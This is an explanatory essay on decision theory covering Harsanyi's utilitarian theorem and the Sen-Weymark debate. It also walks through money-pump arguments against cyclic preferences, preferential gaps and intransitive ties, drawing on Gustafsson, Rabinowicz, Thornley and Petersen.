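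Another idea is to measure strength of preference by how reliably someone makes a choice. Baccelli and Mongin retell Leonard Savage's counterexample. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and slightly favours the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a fancy bicycle, and slightly favours the bicycle. But he chooses the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitating. If hesitation meant a small difference in utility, the large difference between the two bicycles would have to be the sum of two small ones.

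### Harsanyi's sum of utilities

What the numbers measure matters most when someone wants to add them up across people. In the 1950s John Harsanyi used the new theory to defend the utilitarian sum. One of his theorems assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries and society's ranking all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes a Pareto condition: if everyone weakly prefers one lottery to another, society does too, and its preference is strict if anyone's is. Harsanyi proved that a sum of people's utilities, in suitable units, must then represent society's ranking.

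Suppose a planner has to choose a dish for Ana and Ben to share, and their utilities are as follows.

| Dish | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 0 |
| Pasta | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Soup | 0 | 1 |

The planner dislikes inequality, so she adds the square roots of Ana's and Ben's utilities. Curry and soup both score 1, and pasta scores about 1.41. A lottery with a 0.6 chance of curry and a 0.4 chance of soup gives Ana an expected utility of 0.6 and Ben 0.4, so both are indifferent between the lottery and the pasta. By the Pareto condition, the planner must be indifferent too. But the lottery's expected score is 1, so she strictly prefers the pasta. She could avoid the conflict by adding the utilities themselves, with any positive weights.

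Harsanyi gave a second argument, in which an impartial observer chooses between societies without knowing who she will be. If she has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, she will choose the society with the highest sum of utilities.

The economist Amartya Sen replied that neither argument is about utilitarianism, because utilitarians want to add up wellbeing. If each person's utility for lotteries is the square root of her wellbeing, adding the utilities gives extra weight to people who are badly off, which utilitarians reject. Sen accepted that the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers are useful for predicting choices under risk, but saw no obligation to use them whenever one talks about welfare. Harsanyi called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation", since Sen would be using the numbers to judge policies while refusing to call them welfare.

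John Weymark later stated Sen's objection formally. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) suggest that the objection succeeded partly for the wrong reasons. Economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse it without examining it closely, and those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still found their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

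Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi in a different way. She imagines someone moving cubic packages who wonders whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until he specifies twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. Greaves thinks "wellbeing" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but the meaning of the word didn't determine how much better. On this view, Harsanyi gave the word a more precise meaning rather than confusing utility with wellbeing. He then showed that, on that meaning, society should add up people's wellbeing.

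Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar comparison with temperature, which was at first only an ordering of hotter and colder and became cardinal as thermometry developed. The comparison helps Harsanyi only if no other way of making wellbeing precise is just as good. Someone who thinks that Ana's pasta is halfway between her soup and her curry already has another way in mind, even if they can't measure it.

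Greaves does accept one criticism, that Ana's choices between lotteries don't give her utilities a common unit with Ben's. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports at most a weighted sum of wellbeing. To get the plain utilitarian sum, we need a further reason to give everyone the same weight.

The argument over the word "wellbeing" also matters less for policy than it seems to. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's axioms must rank policies by some weighted sum of the utilities, whether or not she calls them wellbeing. To avoid that conclusion, she has to reject an axiom, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967 when he questioned independence for society. Suppose there is one portion of curry, and giving it to Ana would be as good as giving it to Ben. Independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ana. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Ben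 a fair chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that getting the curry by a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it by favouritism, but then society's ranking has to take account of fairness as well as who gets the curry.

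## Does the money pump show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

The money pump gives a good reason to think that cyclic preferences are irrational, but the argument depends on a disputed principle about choosing over time. The theorems about utility functions assume transitivity, so they can't justify it. A money pump would partly justify it by showing that an agent with cyclic preferences will knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free. An agent that plans ahead can escape the best-known version. Later versions work even against such an agent, unless it can be rational to stick to a plan one would now prefer to abandon.

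### Three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955. In it, Mr S. can have one of three university posts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gains a rank and gives up only $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 matters more to him than the extra prestige.

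Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes what happens next. Mr S. is due to get contract C, and the department head offers him B for a small payment, since "the difference must be worth something to you". Mr S. pays $25, then another $25 to exchange B for A. As he walks away, the head remembers that Mr S. prefers C to A. A third $25 payment would leave Mr S. with C again and $75 less.

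The name "money pump" came ten years later. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson notes that Davidson and his co-authors may have wanted to show only that Mr S. would regret whichever contract he chose.

The standard version of the pump needs just one payment. Mr S. starts with contract A. A− is the same contract with a loss of $25, and we assume that he still prefers A− to B. The head offers him C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, then A− in exchange for B. If Mr S. follows his preference each time, he accepts all three offers and pays $25 for a contract he already had.

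This assumes that if someone strictly prefers one option to another, she would give up at least a little to get it. Otherwise Mr S. could have cyclic preferences and never pay for anything. Gustafsson states the assumption in terms of a *souring*, a version of an option that is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If a rational agent strictly prefers X to Y, it must also strictly prefer some souring of X to Y. The souring need not involve money, and losing money isn't irrational if one doesn't care about it.

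The assumption may fail for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible steps, such as the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. For such a person, Gustafsson replaces the certain loss with a small chance of a loss. The exploiter then profits only sometimes, but still risks nothing.

### Seeing the offers coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that Mr S. would see what was happening and stop trading. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, quotes Schick's remark that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders". If the head knows which offers are coming and Mr S. does not, losing $25 may show only that Mr S. was badly informed. The argument therefore works only if Mr S. knows the whole sequence of offers in advance.

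He can then use *backward induction*. He works out what he would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide what he would do at the offer before it, and continues back to the first.

| Offer in the standard pump | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A− for B | A− | B | Accept |
| Second: B for C | A−, because he would accept the third offer | C | Refuse |
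| First: C for A | C, because he would refuse the second offer | A | Accept |

The second row assumes that he prefers C to A−, which is plausible because he prefers C even to A. He therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and leaves with C without paying anything.

For a time, many philosophers thought this reply defeated the money pump, and Rabinowicz defended the reply in 1995. Two years later he found a pump that works against people who use backward induction. The head again makes three offers, but whenever Mr S. refuses one, the head repeats it.

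In a simplified version with one payment, the result depends only on how many offers Mr S. accepts. He keeps A if he accepts none, and gets C if he accepts one, B if he accepts two and A− if he accepts three. He prefers each of these results to the one before it. He will therefore accept the last offer, whatever he did earlier. Knowing this, he will also accept the second, because that adds one to his total. At the first offer, he can predict that he will accept the other two, so he is choosing between B and A−. He prefers A−, so he accepts all three offers and pays for the contract he started with.

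In the standard pump, he could escape by refusing the second offer, because a refusal ended the trading. If the head repeats the offers, refusing one only leaves him a step further back in the cycle when the trading stops.

### Trusting one's later self

Backward induction requires Mr S. to predict that he would choose rationally even after making a mistake, and it isn't obvious that he should predict this. Suppose he expects that, if he accepted the first of the repeated offers, he would become muddled and refuse the other two. Accepting would then leave him with C. If he expects to choose sensibly after refusing, refusing would leave him with B, which he prefers to C. So he should refuse. Since accepting would then be a mistake, he predicts muddle only after a mistake. His predictions are therefore consistent, and he avoids the money pump.

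Dougherty argues in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that the problem is worse. If Mr S. imagines having refused two offers he should have accepted, the best explanation might be that he tends to choose badly. That would give him little reason to predict that he would choose well when he gets the third offer.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the problem by changing the order of the offers. Mr S. has contract A, and the head first invites him to pay $25 to keep it. If he refuses, the head offers him B for A. If he refuses that too, the head offers him C for A. The trading stops as soon as he accepts an offer.

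| Offer in the upfront pump | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C, because he would accept the third offer | Accept |
| First: A− for A | A− | B, because he would accept the second offer | Accept |

He pays $25 at the start because he knows he would otherwise take B. Yet he could have kept A without paying by refusing three times.

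In this pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so we can reach the same result without assuming anything about how Mr S. would behave after an irrational choice. We need only assume that, at any point he can reach without making an irrational choice, he is still rational and expects to be rational at any later such point.

Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then he is still rational when he reaches the second offer. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. He would then expect to choose rationally at the third offer and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational, and he would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. He prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer is irrational, which contradicts the first supposition.

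The same proof doesn't work when the head repeats the offers. If refusing the first offer is rational, it leads to B. To get a contradiction, we would have to show that accepting leads to A−. But if accepting is a mistake, we have assumed nothing about what Mr S. would do next.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying at the first offer clearly makes sense if Mr S. expects that refusing would lead him to take B. One objection is that we can't blame him for failing to keep A, because he can't make his later self refuse C. Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational given Mr S.'s preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves, because their cycle stops Mr S. from securing A.

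The upfront pump also works on longer cycles. With ten options, the head first asks Mr S. to pay for the one he already has, then offers him the other nine in the order of the cycle. The loss can also be large. Suppose a one-cent difference never changes which contract Mr S. prefers, however much he is already paying. The head can then prepare more than a hundred million offers, going round the cycle repeatedly, with each offer costing a cent more than the next. Mr S. accepts the first and pays just over $1 million to keep A. Few people's preferences would stay fixed through losses of that size, but a single payment of any size is enough for the argument.

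Dougherty avoids predictions altogether. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much ice cream she has, she prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers to swap her pint of vanilla for strawberry at a small charge, her pint of strawberry for chocolate, and her pint of chocolate for vanilla. Each swap gives her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two offers. If she accepts all three, she again has a pint of each flavour, but less money.

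This is *dominance* reasoning, in which one option is better whatever else happens. It doesn't work for Mr S., who can't hold three professorships at once. It also fails if Jones's preferences between flavours change with the amount she has, or if one decision affects the others. For example, if refusing the first swap would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it and keep her money. Dougherty thinks one decision can't affect another if her choices don't change her preferences and she decides only on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because an earlier choice could still make her less rational, so that she turned down swaps she wanted.

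### Avoiding bad endings

The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that people with cyclic preferences could protect themselves by *self-regulation*. Roughly, Mr S. should avoid any step that could lead, through later rational choices, to a result he would not have picked in a direct choice among all possible results.

To apply this rule, he must be able to choose from a set in which, for each option, there is another he prefers. One way is to reject an option only if he prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. He then rejects A−, because he prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option A− beats. He may still choose A, B or C. Self-regulation therefore requires him to refuse the first offer in the upfront pump, so he never pays.

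Gustafsson replies that the proof about the first offer still applies. Refusing leads to B, and Mr S. prefers A− to B, so he ought to pay. Ahmed answers that self-regulators still avoid exploitation. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant because the question is whether cyclic preferences are rational, not whether people who have them can be exploited. He seems to dismiss Ahmed's answer too quickly, because the danger of exploitation was supposed to be what made cyclic preferences irrational.

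Gustafsson's second reply is better. Suppose the head will give Mr S. one of the three contracts by a fair draw. Before the draw, Mr S. can pay $25 to have no further offers. If he doesn't, the head will then offer to swap the contract he draws for the one he prefers to it, for $50. He would get C instead of A, A instead of B, or B instead of C. Suppose each swap is worth $50 to him, so that he would always accept.

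The swaps don't change his chances, because each contract still has a probability of one third. He would be paying $50 for the same lottery he could have had for free. Before the draw, he is therefore choosing between losing $25 and losing $50. Self-regulation can't help him, because both choices lead to something worse than the free draw. He prefers the smaller loss, so he pays $25.

### Sticking to a plan

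The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed *resolute choice* instead. Mr S. could decide at the start to refuse all three offers in the upfront pump, and then stick to that decision. He would keep A and pay nothing.

Mr S. first has to choose a plan. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle "vicious" if a person who has it can't rationally choose from all the options in it, and "benign" if she can. If his cycle were vicious, he would have no result worth planning for. McClennen assumes that there is always such a result, so let's suppose that Mr S. settles on A.

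The difficulty comes at the third offer, when he has A and prefers C. If he keeps A, he acts against his own preference at the moment of choice. Gustafsson considers this irrational, provided the agent's preferences already reflect everything the agent cares about.

McClennen thought that adopting a plan changes how a resolute person evaluates the later choices, so Mr S. would no longer prefer C to A at the third offer. But then Mr S. avoids the pump by giving up one of his cyclic preferences. Gustafsson points out that if people must change their preferences to avoid the pump, the money-pump argument has succeeded.

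Perhaps making a plan could leave Mr S. unable to accept the later offers. In that case he had an extra option at the start, which was to commit himself to refusing them. The head could use a different sequence without this option, or make the option too expensive to be worth taking.

Mr S. might instead care about keeping to his plans, or about not being a money pump. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, since a past decision gives him no reason to act on it now and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. This reply is less convincing, because many people value keeping their resolutions and it isn't clear that they are making a mistake. But if Mr S. values keeping to his plans, breaking one changes the outcome, and whether his preferences are still cyclic depends on which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about.

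Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He treats resoluteness as a kind of self-control that varies between people and usually weakens over longer periods. It is useful, and someone who knows she will carry out a plan should take this into account. But he doesn't think rationality requires it, so a person can choose rationally at every moment and still lack the self-control to avoid a pump.

### Do past options matter?

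Most of these disputes concern *decision-tree separability*, a principle that backward induction assumes. According to this principle, what is rational at a choice point depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it could have taken earlier.

The best argument for separability compares Mr S. with Ms T., who has the same preferences. She walks into the office with contract A, and the head makes her a single offer, C for A. Mr S. faces the same choice after refusing two other offers. They both have the same contract, preferences and possible futures, so if it is rational for her to take C, it's hard to see why it would be irrational for him.

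The past often does seem to matter. If a fair coin toss gives Ana the only portion of curry, someone who cares about fairness would not then hand it to Ben. Gustafsson answers a similar example from the economist Mark Machina by counting fairness as part of the outcome, just as a defender of Harsanyi could in reply to Diamond. We then don't also need to consider options that are no longer available. The same answer works for promises and debts.

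But separability leads Mr S. to A−, even though he can see at the beginning that refusing every offer would leave him with A, which he prefers. The philosopher David Gauthier thought it could be rational to follow a plan when doing so is better than never having adopted it. Mr S.'s plan to refuse everything meets this condition at the third offer, because without it he would have ended up with A−. Gustafsson objects that by then A− is no longer available and the alternative to A is C. That is correct, but it counts against the plan only if we should ignore options that are no longer available, and Gauthier denies that we should.

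Gustafsson also uses separability in a money pump for independence, the axiom that people violate in Allais's example with the $1 million. Anyone who thinks those choices are reasonable must reject one of Gustafsson's assumptions, and separability is an obvious candidate. Their reason for rejecting it would not depend on wanting to defend cyclic preferences.

Still, Mr S. has a problem whether or not separability is true. He can follow the plan that looks best from the start, or he can choose what he prefers at each step, but he can't do both. Someone with a complete and transitive ranking of the contracts can always do both in sequences like these, because the best contract she can reach at the start remains the best as long as she moves towards it. Mr S.'s conflict seems to count against his preferences even if he has enough self-control never to lose a dollar. But it doesn't prove that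 they are irrational, since someone with good reasons for each preference in the cycle might keep them and accept the conflict.

### Losing money and being irrational

Exploiters like the department head are rare, and people can refuse to deal with them. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis on the same worry about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis argued that a person open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not "some sneaky Dutchman" comes along to take advantage.

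Gustafsson similarly claims that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation. Otherwise, Mr S.'s rationality would depend on whether his department head happened to exploit his preferences.

Rabinowicz's deeper objection is that we should judge attitudes partly by the reasons for them, and not just by their consequences. In his example, a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that somebody will brainwash her, leaving her only 50 per cent confident of a claim. She now thinks that, if this happens, the claim will still have a 75 per cent chance of being true.

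A bookmaker sells her two bets. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if there is no brainwashing. Both are fair by her present estimates. If there is no brainwashing, she loses the $1. If there is, she makes $4 on the first bet, but she then thinks the second is worth only $10 and sells it back for that amount, losing $5 on it and $1 overall.

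Backward induction doesn't protect her from exploitation if the bookmaker adds a small bonus to each bet and will make the later offer whatever she does now. Yet she can reasonably distrust her future opinions. Rabinowicz concludes that being exploitable is not enough to make someone irrational.

Rabinowicz admits that the analogy with Mr S. is imperfect, because Mr S. doesn't expect his preferences to get worse. Rabinowicz therefore adds the case of a married couple who share their property. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. If they start with X, a trader can charge her to swap X for Y, then charge him to swap Y for Z, then charge her to swap Z for X. The couple pay three times and end up with X again, although neither has cyclic preferences or has made a mistake. Perhaps Mr S. at the first offer and Mr S. at the third are like two people who fail to coordinate.

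Gustafsson answers a similar defence, based on people who do worse together because they want different things. Mr S. wants the same things throughout and knows at each offer what he chose earlier, so nothing should stop him from coordinating with himself. This seems right, and it makes the cycle a better explanation of his loss than a lack of self-control. But in their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether exploitability shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

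In 2013 Gustafsson tried to show that cyclic preferences are irrational without appealing to exploitation. If Mr S. has to choose one of the three contracts, he will prefer another to whichever he takes. This argument needs no sequence of offers and no assumption about separability. Levy replies that preferences between pairs may not settle what someone prefers when all three are available. Mr S. could choose at random, or use some other rule for larger sets, and be content with the result. This reply has some force, since the rule that Gustafsson uses to discuss self-regulation is a way of choosing from a cycle. *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* also rejects Gustafsson's argument, and concludes that the problem with cycles is essentially about choices made over time.

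Merely ending up with less than you could have had doesn't show irrationality either. Someone might offer you more and more money without end, but take it all back and charge you a fee if you never stop accepting. You have to stop somewhere, and wherever you stop, you turn down a larger sum. Anyone who prefers more money to less faces this problem. Gustafsson therefore limits his principle to paying an exploiter for something you could have kept by walking away.

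### What a successful pump proves

The upfront pump shows that rational strict preferences are acyclic, for cycles of any length, if six assumptions are true.

| Assumption | How Mr S. could defend his cycle if it were false |
|---|---|
| A strict preference survives at least one souring | He could refuse to pay anything for what he prefers |
| He stays rational, and trusts himself to, wherever he can arrive without a mistake | He could reasonably predict a later mistake that would keep him from taking B |
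| Decision-tree separability | He could keep A because that was his plan |
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep by refusing every offer | He could treat the $25 as a reasonable price for controlling his later choices |
| The sequence of offers is possible | He could point out that nobody can offer him these options in this order |
| Preferences that force irrational choices in one possible situation are irrational in all | He could keep the cycle as long as he never met such an exploiter |

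Acyclicity is a much weaker condition than the completeness and transitivity that a utility function requires. The upfront pump doesn't work on the shopper whose indifference curves cross, or on someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, because neither has a preference cycle to exploit.

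## Can an agent with ties or gaps in its ranking be exploited?

An agent with preferential gaps can lose money in a series of trades, but its preferences don't require it to, and it can avoid the loss by taking account of the options it has already turned down. An agent with intransitive ties is easier to exploit, because small payments usually turn its ties into a cycle of strict preferences. Philosophers have designed money pumps for both kinds of agent, but the one for gaps is less convincing.

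### The egg and the album

In an example from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Clara owns a Fabergé egg and a dealer has found her long-lost wedding album. She can have only one of them, and she doesn't strictly prefer either. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg once the dealer added a dollar to it. She still has no preference, so she has a preferential gap. Taking a dollar away from the egg, or adding one to the album, doesn't give her a preference either. Gaps can have limits, though, and she might well choose the egg if it came with a million dollars.

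We can't tell whether Clara has a gap just by making her choose. If the dealer insists, she will pick something, perhaps by tossing a coin, and she would do the same if she were indifferent. Her choices may even look cyclic: over several days she might choose the album over the egg with a dollar, the plain egg over the album, and the egg with a dollar over the plain egg. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) cites the economist Michael Mandler for the point that someone with transitive but incomplete preferences can choose in cycles when forced to choose.

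Many people find gaps like Clara's reasonable. Jean-Paul Sartre described a choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country, and few of us would call someone irrational for being unable to rank the two. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), many people have defended Aumann's doubts about completeness.

People often object that completeness demands too much, since nobody has compared every pair of things. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. Similarly, a calculator can work out any sum without storing the sum of every pair of numbers. On this view, never having thought about the album wouldn't be enough to give Clara a gap, but she has one because she still can't rank it against the egg after comparing them.

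### A loss her preferences permit

The simplest money pump against an agent with gaps in her ranking has two offers, and Clara knows about both in advance. The dealer first offers her the album in exchange for the egg. If she accepts, he offers her the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar.

She has a gap between the egg and the album, so accepting the first offer doesn't go against her preferences. Accepting the second doesn't either, because she also has a gap between the album and the egg less a dollar. But if she accepts both, she has followed a dominated strategy, because she ends up with the egg less a dollar when she could have kept the egg for free.

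Mr S.'s cyclic preferences compelled him to pay. Clara's preferences allow her to accept both offers, but also to keep the egg, or to take the album and stop. Gustafsson calls a pump like this "non-forcing" and admits that it is a poor way to make money, since the dealer might end up trading an album for an egg, which he may not want.

Clara can't always avoid the risk by refusing to trade. In a money pump from the economist Peter Hammond, she first chooses between two menus. One offers the album for free or the egg for a dollar, and the other offers the egg for free or the album for a dollar. Whichever menu she picks, her preferences then allow her to pay a dollar for an item she could have had for free from the other menu. Her preferences don't require her to do this, so the dealer can't count on it either.

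### Remembering what she turned down

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option if the agent strictly prefers one it has already turned down. In the simplest pump, if Clara gives up the egg for the album, she won't then buy the egg back for a dollar, because she prefers the egg she gave up to the egg less a dollar. In Hammond's pump, she takes the album from the first menu or the egg from the second, and loses nothing.

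Thornley also argues that following the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. Suppose Clara can take X now, or wait and choose between Y and Z. She knows this and can predict her later choice, so she won't wait if she strictly prefers X to both Y and Z. The policy would conflict with her preferences only if it ruled out one of the later options, say Y, because she strictly prefers X to it, and left her with Z even though she strictly prefers Y to Z. But if her strict preferences are transitive, she also strictly prefers X to Z, so she would have taken X instead of waiting. The same reasoning works for longer sequences.

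The proof needs transitive strict preferences. Without them, Clara might strictly prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a gap between X and Z, and the policy could then make her take Z when she would rather have Y. The proof also requires that she know the offers and be able to plan ahead. If she gives up the egg expecting the album, and the dealer then offers her only the egg less a dollar or the egg less two dollars, the policy rules out both. She has then lost money because the dealer misled her, so her loss is no evidence that her preferences are at fault.

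*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen, states and extends this result formally, as part of a debate about the design of AI agents. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. Without a policy, Clara is unexploitable in the simplest money pump but not opportunistic.

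Petersen's rule builds on one that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). At each point, Clara considers every plan still open to her and rejects any plan strictly worse than another, as well as any plan she ranks equal to a rejected one. Petersen adds that, among the remaining plans, Clara must avoid any that was strictly worse than a plan she could have followed earlier.

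An agent who follows this rule, picking a plan and reconsidering it at every step, always ends up with something that was acceptable at the start, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent combines the rule with backward induction, the result holds without that condition. Combining backward induction with Bradley's original rule doesn't guarantee the result.

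Petersen assumes *strong acyclicity*, which means that no chain of weak preferences leads back to its starting point if any preference in the chain is strict. He doesn't need to assume that strict preferences are transitive.

Petersen argues that Clara's policy doesn't close her gaps, even though once she has taken the album, she refuses the egg less a dollar every time, as if she preferred the album. Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that the mule prefers hay. Similarly, if the dealer had first offered Clara a choice between the album and the egg less a dollar, she might have taken the egg.

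A related worry is that, over many trades, Clara will turn down so many options that she eventually behaves as if her ranking were complete. Petersen finds that, for agents who don't foresee their later choices, no gaps in the ranking close unless new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare limits how complete its preferences can become.

### A pump for cautious people

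Gustafsson also thinks Clara can avoid the simplest pump, but for a different reason. He argues that a series of choices can be irrational only if at least one of the choices is irrational or the agent's preferences or beliefs are. Clara can only act at particular moments, so a rule that forbade the series but none of its choices could never guide her.

If decision-tree separability is true, the second choice in the simplest pump isn't irrational. By then Clara can get only the album or the egg less a dollar, and she doesn't prefer either to the other. Her mistake must therefore be giving up the egg. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so it is irrational for Clara to give up the egg even if she would have kept the album. In general, an agent shouldn't give up an option if that leads to a choice between a souring of the option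 and something the agent doesn't strictly prefer to the souring.

This caution protects Clara from the simplest pump, but Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump exploits it. Clara owns the egg, and the dealer makes her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer in the precaution pump | Result if she accepts | Possible results if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: the album less a dollar for the egg | Album less $1 | Egg | Either |
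| Third: the album for the egg | Album | Egg, or album less $1 | Accept |
| Second: pay $2 to keep the egg | Egg less $2 | Album | Either |
| First: pay $1 to keep the egg | Egg less $1 | Egg less $2, or album | Accept |

At the fourth offer, she has a gap between the egg and the album less a dollar, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the album less a dollar, when accepting it would give her the album. She has nothing to gain from that risk, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she is then choosing between the egg less two dollars and the album, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg less two dollars, and couldn't give her anything she prefers to the egg less one dollar. So she accepts the first offer and pays a dollar,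 although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

The pump works only if Clara's gap remains after a small loss on either side, and Gustafsson argues that it must. If she finds the comparison so hard that taking a dollar from the egg's side doesn't settle it, some small loss on the album's side shouldn't either. As with the upfront pump, he doesn't have to assume that Clara would stay rational after an irrational choice. If small differences in money never settle the comparison, the dealer can also add more rounds at the beginning and charge her a large sum to avoid them all.

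Thornley's policy still protects her. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has already turned down the album, so she won't take the album less a dollar. Refusing the third offer is therefore safe. If she reaches the second offer, she has already refused to pay one dollar for the egg, so she won't pay two. So refusing the first offer can lead only to the egg or the album. She prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar, and doesn't prefer the egg less a dollar to the album, so, being cautious, she now refuses.

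On its own, however, the policy can still let Clara lose a dollar, because she hasn't turned anything down yet at the first offer. If she is certain that she would later take the album, she may compare it with the egg less a dollar, have no preference between them, and pay. Petersen's rule prevents this by requiring her to compare whole plans. Paying a dollar for the egg is strictly worse than refusing every offer, so she rejects that plan at the start.

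### Does it matter that she had the chance?

Gustafsson considers a similar defence, in which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that this is less demanding than resolute choice, which would make Mr S. keep contract A while preferring C. He also accepts that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he rejects that requirement because of separability.

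Suppose Clara planned to keep the egg and has reached the fourth offer. She ruled out the album less a dollar because she could have had the album itself. The album itself is now unavailable, so that reason no longer applies. If only the options that remain matter, she can reasonably take the album less a dollar.

Perhaps Clara needs only to know that she will follow the policy, without claiming that rationality requires it. That wouldn't violate separability. But Gustafsson doesn't mention the agent's beliefs in his argument for caution. He concludes that it is irrational for Clara to refuse the album at the third offer, even if she is certain that she will keep the egg at the fourth.

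This is hard to believe. If Clara is certain that she will keep the egg, she is in effect choosing between the egg and the album, and she has no preference between them. An agent using backward induction acts on its predictions about its later choices, so it is odd to make her ignore this one. Gustafsson thinks the puzzlement comes from a related idea, that if an agent is certain it will follow a tie-breaking rule, it would be irrational to break the rule later. That idea would block his argument, but it conflicts with separability.

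Rabinowicz suggested a case in which a series of choices is irrational although no single choice is. Suppose Clara is torn between two complete rankings. One puts the album above the egg, and the other puts the egg above the album even if the egg costs her a dollar. She trades the egg for the album, wrongly confident that she won't trade back, but later gives up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. Each trade makes sense on one of the rankings, but on both she would have done better to keep the egg. Gustafsson replies that if the series is irrational but no single choice is, nothing guides her away from completing the series at any point.

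If she followed Thornley's policy, she would not buy back the egg. If rationality requires her to follow it, then buying back the egg is irrational, and Gustafsson's principle about series of choices still holds. But then what she can rationally choose depends on an option she no longer has, which violates separability.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability altogether, but a defender of gaps doesn't have to. She could accept that past options never justify acting against a present preference and still think they can matter when the agent's preferences don't settle the choice. If Clara loses a dollar, we can blame the way she chose rather than her gap, because Clara, unlike Mr S., can follow the best plan without acting against her preferences. The precaution pump is therefore weaker evidence against gaps than the upfront pump is against cycles.

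### Turning ties into a cycle

An exploiter has to add small payments before using the upfront pump against someone with intransitive ties. In Luce's original coffee example, a drinker prefers one cube of sugar to five. The experimenter prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between adjacent cups, so he is indifferent between them.

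Suppose he would pay up to $5 to swap the sweetest cup for the least sweet, and a seller charges him $4.50 for the swap. The seller then offers him a cent to take a slightly sweeter cup, which tastes the same to him. He accepts, and keeps accepting the same offer for each next cup. After 400 of these swaps he has the sweetest cup again and has got back $4, so he has lost 50 cents.

If the drinker knew about all the offers, he could plan ahead and avoid this loss. But with the cents included, his strict preferences between combinations of coffee and money form a cycle, which an exploiter can use in the upfront pump instead.

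The same method works on the shopper whose indifference curves cross. She is indifferent between A (four loaves and four litres of milk) and B (two loaves and eight litres), and between A and C (three loaves and nine litres), but strictly prefers C to B. Small charges turn the two indifferences into strict preferences as follows.

| Her original attitude | What the charge does | Resulting preference |
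|---|---|---|
| She strictly prefers C to B | A charge of 2p is too small to reverse this | C less 2p over B |
| She is indifferent between A and C | The 2p charge on C breaks the tie, and she would even pay 1p to have A | A less 1p over C less 2p |
| She is indifferent between A and B | The 1p charge on A breaks the tie | B over A less 1p |

She now strictly prefers B to A minus 1p, A minus 1p to C minus 2p, and C minus 2p to B. These preferences form a cycle, so the upfront money pump applies.

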